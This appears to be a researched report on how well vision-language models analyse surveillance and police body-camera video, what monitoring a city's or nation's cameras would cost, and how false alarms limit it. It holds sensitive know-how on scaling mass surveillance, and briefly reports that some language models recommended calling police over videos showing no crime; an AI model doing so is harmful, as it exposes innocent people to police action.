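Researchers at Delft University of Technology, one of them from a police AI laboratory, tested four small open models, without retraining them, on videos of violence (Benschop, Meo and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluation of Vision-LLMs in Surveillance Video*). The models had between four and eight billion weights. Each model described a clip in words, and a second program chose the label that best fitted the description. On real videos that showed either a fight or ordinary behaviour, the models were right 82 to 86 percent of the time, with false-alarm rates of 8.5 to 24.5 percent.

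The researchers also blurred people's faces, which lowered accuracy by only two to five percentage points but raised false alarms by up to 10.5. Blurring would therefore do little to stop an agency from using such a model to monitor what people do. Benschop and colleagues conclude that the models show promise for simple tasks like detecting fights but are "not yet reliable enough for complex, autonomous surveillance".

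A newer experiment, *VESSI* (Cavasin, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to what a police control room would do. It tested four open models of about seven billion weights each on 950 surveillance videos covering 13 kinds of crime and accident. For every second of footage, each model received one still frame and a yes-or-no question, such as whether the frame showed fighting. The researchers then labelled 5,909 frames by hand to see how often each model was right. Some of them work for the Italian company CY4GATE.

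| Model | Flagged, of frames that showed the event | Flagged, of frames that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 25% | 6% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 41% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-VL | 78% | 55% |
| InstructBLIP | 95% | 82% |

InstructBLIP found nearly everything because it answered yes almost every time. Qwen2.5-VL was much more selective but missed three in four of the frames it should have flagged. Those misses matter less than they seem to, because one flagged frame is enough to make an officer look at a video, and Qwen2.5-VL flagged at least one frame in 67 percent of the videos. Some of those flags will have been on the wrong frames.

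Qwen2.5-VL did far better on uneventful footage. When Cavasin and colleagues asked it about all 13 kinds of event in 50 ordinary videos, it answered yes for only about 0.07 percent of frames. Most cameras show nothing of interest most of the time, so this figure is probably more relevant to a city's camera network than the 6 percent in the table, which comes from videos that contained a crime or an accident.

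Cavasin and colleagues also report that the model cut review time by more than 85 percent. They compared the model's running time with the length of the videos and did not time any human reviewers.

Neither experiment included a closed model. *SOVABench* (Rabasseda, Nasrollahi and colleagues, 2026) compared open-weight and closed models on clips of vehicles from real surveillance cameras. Given a clip of somebody loading a car, for example, the system had to find clips of similar actions in a collection of almost 10,000. Each model described every clip in words, and another program compared the descriptions.

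The score, out of 100, is higher when the right clips appear near the top of the results. Random ordering would score 3.4. The open model MiniCPM-V 4.5, which has about eight billion weights, scored 38.3, and Google's closed Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 33.2. A much larger open model, Qwen3-VL with 235 billion weights, scored 29.1. This suggests that a bigger model is not always better at this task. It does not show that open models beat the best closed ones, because Gemini 2.5 Flash was one of Google's cheaper models.

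All the models failed to reliably tell opposite actions apart, such as loading a car and unloading it, which people find easy. The best model scored 53.9, while random ordering would have scored 50.3. An officer would have learned almost nothing from the models about whether a suspect had put a bag into a car or taken one out. The models sometimes described objects that weren't there, left out the important movement, or recognised the action but got its direction backwards.

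Footage from police body cameras is harder still to analyse, because the cameras move with the officer. Visibility is also poor and important events are rare, according to the survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026). The study behind the one-in-four error rate mentioned earlier used 185 hours of body-camera footage from police in three states and Washington, DC. Thirty-three students marked whether an officer in each clip ran, handcuffed someone, drew a weapon or gave medical help. According to Princeton Engineering, the best of 12 models were right about 77 percent of the time on one-minute clips, and the worst 11 percent.

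That result may understate how well models would do with street cameras, which stay still. It is also dated, because the models tested included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from the first half of 2025, and their makers have replaced them several times since. Today's best models could well do better than 77 percent, since the jump in furniture scores shows that visual skills can improve quickly. However, the Princeton researchers found that models had improved much less on body-camera video than on programming.

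Describing a scene is also easier than deciding what to do about it. Researchers at MIT and Penn State found that language models might recommend calling the police over home-surveillance videos that showed no crime, and that different models often disagreed about the same video (MIT EECS, *AI could lead to inconsistent outcomes in home surveillance*). An agency could avoid this weakness by using the model only to describe the footage.

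### Counting and following people

Following a person from frame to frame is closer to what people fear than spotting a burglary. *Molmo2* (Clark, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best comparison of open and closed models on this task. Its main model has eight billion weights, and researchers at AI2 and the University of Washington trained it to point at and track things in videos. They published the weights, training data and code.

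Molmo2 counted correctly in only 35.5 percent of videos, about the same as the closed models GPT-5 (35.8 percent) and Gemini 3 Pro (37.1 percent). Bengio and colleagues also give counting objects in an image as an example of a simple task that leading systems get wrong. A model like Molmo2 could not reliably estimate the size of a demonstration.

The open model, Molmo2, was clearly better than Gemini 3 Pro at tracking something in a video from a typed description. Molmo2 scored 56.2 out of 100 for how closely its outlines matched the true ones. Gemini 3 Pro scored 44.6 in the paper's detailed results, but the paper's summary gives 41.1.

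The results for people were more mixed. By the same measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 50.0, Gemini 3 Pro 44.5 and Molmo2 43.1. An older open Molmo model combined with SAM 2, an open program that outlines objects, scored 52.7. On another measure, which also checks whether the model keeps track of which person is which, Molmo2 scored 48.0 and Gemini 3 Pro 29.2. This measure probably matters more for following one person through a crowd. Part of the gap may come from the format, because the closed models were bad at giving points and Clark and colleagues had to use the centres of the boxes the models drew instead.

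Closed models did much better on long videos. Molmo2 averaged 64 percent on a group of long-video tests, while Gemini 3 Pro averaged 79 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 80 percent. Clark and colleagues blame Molmo2's lower score on a shortage of long training videos and of computing power. An agency can partly avoid the problem by cutting its footage into short clips and storing a description of each. It would then mainly need a model that handles long videos to answer questions about patterns over many hours, and a database might be enough even for those.

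Open models' general lag is therefore a poor guide to how well they analyse camera footage. They were ahead on the vehicle test and in most kinds of tracking, level in counting and well behind on long videos. Molmo2's success in tracking probably comes more from its training examples than from its general intelligence, and an agency with its own footage could train a model for its cameras in the same way. None of these tests covered the hardest part of surveillance, which is following someone across several cameras for days.

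### Whether police already use open models

Nobody appears to have documented a government running an open vision-language model across a city's cameras. The nearest case is a system for police body cameras that Keita, Srbinovska and colleagues built with members of the police department in Rochester, New York (*OmniEye*, 2026).

A single model analyses the footage in 30-second windows, using both picture and sound, and saves a structured description of each window in a database. When an officer asks a question, a software agent searches the database for windows that might contain the answer. The model must analyse those windows again before the agent may cite them, which should catch some of the model's earlier mistakes.

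Keita and colleagues designed the system for training and for reviewing officers' work, uses a city might welcome. But the same steps would work on recordings from street cameras, and an agency could carry them out with an open model. The researchers share the code only with verified law-enforcement and public-safety agencies, so stalkers can't get it from them, but police still can.

The lack of documented cases of open-weight models analysing street-camera footage is weak evidence that there are none. An agency that runs a model on its own machines has no reason to announce it, and companies that sell video search seldom name the models in their products. Outsiders learned about the Chinese police force's supposed list of open models only because somebody pasted a report into ChatGPT.

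### What it costs to watch every camera

Patel's estimate on the Dwarkesh Podcast assumes that America has 100 million surveillance cameras and that a model looks at one frame from each every ten seconds. Each frame becomes 1,000 tokens, the units in which companies price a model's input, and an open model costs $0.10 per million tokens. For one camera over a year, that gives:

- frames = 31,536,000 seconds ÷ 10 = 3,153,600
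- tokens = 3,153,600 × 1,000 = about 3.15 billion
- cost = 3,150 million tokens × $0.10 per million = about $315

For 100 million cameras, the total is about $31.5 billion a year, which Patel rounds to $30 billion. Each assumption can change the total a great deal.

| Cameras | One frame every | Price per million tokens | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 10 seconds | $0.10 | $31.5 billion |
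| 100 million | 1 second | $0.10 | $315 billion |
| 100 million | 1 minute | $0.10 | $5.3 billion |
| 100 million | 10 seconds | $0.01 | $3.15 billion |
| 10,000 | 10 seconds | $0.10 | $3.15 million |
| 10,000 | 1 second | $0.10 | $31.5 million |
| 500 | 10 seconds | $0.10 | $158,000 |

The costs for smaller networks are more worrying than the national total, because few governments need to watch every camera in a country, including those in back rooms and car parks. At $100,000 per police officer, a city with 10,000 cameras would pay about as much as it would to employ 30 officers, and a town with 500 cameras about as much as for one or two.

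One frame every ten seconds is enough to notice a crowd gathering or a van parked all day. It is too slow for much else, since a pedestrian walks about 14 metres in that time and two people can exchange a bag between frames. One frame per second would catch most of what this rate misses, at ten times the cost. Going faster may not help, since MiniCPM-V 4.5 scored slightly worse on the vehicle test with seven frames per second than with one.

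An agency can avoid much of the extra cost by first running a cheap program that detects people, then sending the model only the frames that contain them. If people were in view for a tenth of the day, analysing one frame per second would cost no more than Patel's original estimate.

Patel uses the price of a hosted model, but an agency worried about refusals would buy its own computers. Measurements by Cavasin and colleagues allow a rough estimate of that cost. Qwen2.5-VL took about 0.145 seconds per frame on an RTX 4090, a graphics card made for video games. At one frame every ten seconds per camera, one card could handle about 69 cameras, so 10,000 cameras would need 145 cards. If each card and its share of a computer cost $3,000, the agency would pay $435,000 up front. Electricity for the cards would cost about $41,000 a year at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.

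That is far below the $3.15 million a year in the table, though the comparison understates what the home-built system would cost. In the experiment, the model gave a one-word answer to one question about each frame. Writing a full description or processing a sharper picture takes longer. Even if the agency needed five times as many cards, it would pay about $2.2 million for them and could use them for years. Controls on who may rent large data centres would not stop anyone from doing this with shop-bought cards.

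### What the estimate leaves out

Patel counts only the cost of reading the frames. Companies also charge for a model's answers, usually at a higher rate. Answers of 100 tokens each, at $0.40 per million tokens, would add 40 percent to the bill. Asking a second question about each frame could double the bill.

Connecting the cameras would be harder. Most of the 100 million belong to shops, offices and homeowners, and many record to a device on site. To watch them all, a government would have to persuade or force millions of owners to send in their video, pay for the network capacity and replace the cameras that had stopped working. Better models don't make any of this cheaper. A city that already has its own cameras on one network has paid most of these costs, which is another reason to worry more about cities than about the national total.

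The estimate also omits storage, engineers, the software that links sightings from different cameras, and the people who check what the model finds. Those people may cost more than everything else.

### Whether the price falls tenfold each year

Patel thinks a given level of AI ability becomes ten times cheaper every year, so the $30 billion cost would fall to $3 billion after one year and $300 million after two. He says that by 2030, watching the whole country would cost less than remodelling the White House.

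Much depends on how fast prices actually fall. Starting from $31.5 billion in 2026:

| Yearly fall in price | Cost in 2028 | Cost in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | $315 million | $3.15 million |
| Threefold | $3.5 billion | $389 million |
| Twofold | $7.9 billion | $2.0 billion |

In July 2026 the median leading open model cost only about 15 percent less than GPT-5.2, a closed model from the previous December, according to the investor Tunguz (2026). The cheapest, DeepSeek V4 Flash, cost about 90 percent less. This tenfold difference amounts to a tenfold fall in price only if DeepSeek V4 Flash is as capable as GPT-5.2, which prices alone can't show. These prices are also for language models in general, not for models analysing camera footage.

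A shortage of computing capacity could slow the fall in costs. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. In another episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, a guest said that a megawatt of computing costs $10 million to $15 million and that Anthropic had earned as much as $50 million from one. So the price of a closed model can be several times what it costs to run. An agency with an open model and its own computers avoids that mark-up, but it would have to compete for the same chips.

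Electricity also limits how far the cost can fall. At the speed and power that Cavasin and colleagues measured, analysing one camera's feed would use about 27 kilowatt-hours a year, which would cost $4.10. For 100 million cameras that comes to $410 million, more than Patel's entire budget for 2028. The figure is rough, since the researchers only sampled the card's power use and a well-run data centre would process many frames at once. But it means that two tenfold falls in a row would have to come partly from more efficient models and chips, because cheaper cards and lower profits would not be enough.

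Models will quite likely become more efficient. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer trailed the best models by a year or less. A tenfold fall in cost each year until 2030 is still a bold assumption, but Patel's argument doesn't depend on it, because a city can afford to run a model on 10,000 camera feeds at 2026 prices.

### False alarms

Suppose 10,000 cameras each record 1,000 passers-by a day, which makes 10 million sightings. The police are looking for certain people, who account for 100 of those sightings. The system correctly flags 90 percent of the true sightings and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others:

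- correct alerts = 100 × 0.90 = 90
- false alerts = 9,999,900 × 0.01 = about 100,000
- share of alerts that are correct = 90 ÷ 100,089 = about 0.09 percent

Although the system makes the correct decision 99 percent of the time, only about one alert in 1,100 would be right, because almost nobody who passes a camera is a person being sought.

The numbers are invented, but the tests suggest that they don't make current models look worse than they are. Qwen2.5-VL raised false alarms on only 0.07 percent of frames from ordinary videos. At one frame every ten seconds, 10,000 cameras produce 86 million frames a day, so that rate would give about 60,000 false alerts a day for a single question.

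If an officer needed one minute to check each of the 100,000 alerts, the police would need more than 200 people working eight-hour shifts every day. At $30 an hour, they would cost about $18 million a year, nearly six times as much as the model, and checking the alerts would cost that much even if tokens were free.

The police could reduce the load by raising the threshold for an alert, but they would then miss more of the people they want. They could also send every alert to a second program, such as a specialised face-recognition system. If that program rejected 99 percent of the false alerts and kept 90 percent of the correct ones, officers would receive 81 correct alerts and 1,000 false ones. This assumes that the two programs make different mistakes, but both may wrongly match a man who closely resembles the suspect.

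A police force that has to justify each stop to a court would find alerts hard to use even if one in 13 were correct. The Princeton researchers think 95 percent accuracy would still be too low for body-camera footage. One of them, Max Gonzalez Saez-Diez, says people will always question whether a system helps if it fails in even one case out of 20.

The system has cut 10 million sightings to 100,000, a hundredfold reduction. Olga Russakovsky, who led the Princeton study, expects AI to reduce the time people spend reviewing body-camera footage by at least that factor. A government that doesn't have to justify its stops could use the same system but have analysts check only the 1,000 strongest alerts each day. It would miss some of the people it wanted, but it could look for them again the next day. If it detained the wrong person, that person would suffer most of the harm.

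Errors still limit such a government. It cannot question 100,000 people a day, and officers who chase false alerts have less time for the people their superiors care about. But false alarms mainly affect live monitoring of everyone. If the government already has a name, an analyst can search last month's recordings for that person and discard the false matches in an afternoon. A model that misses half the sightings may still show where the person goes every Tuesday.
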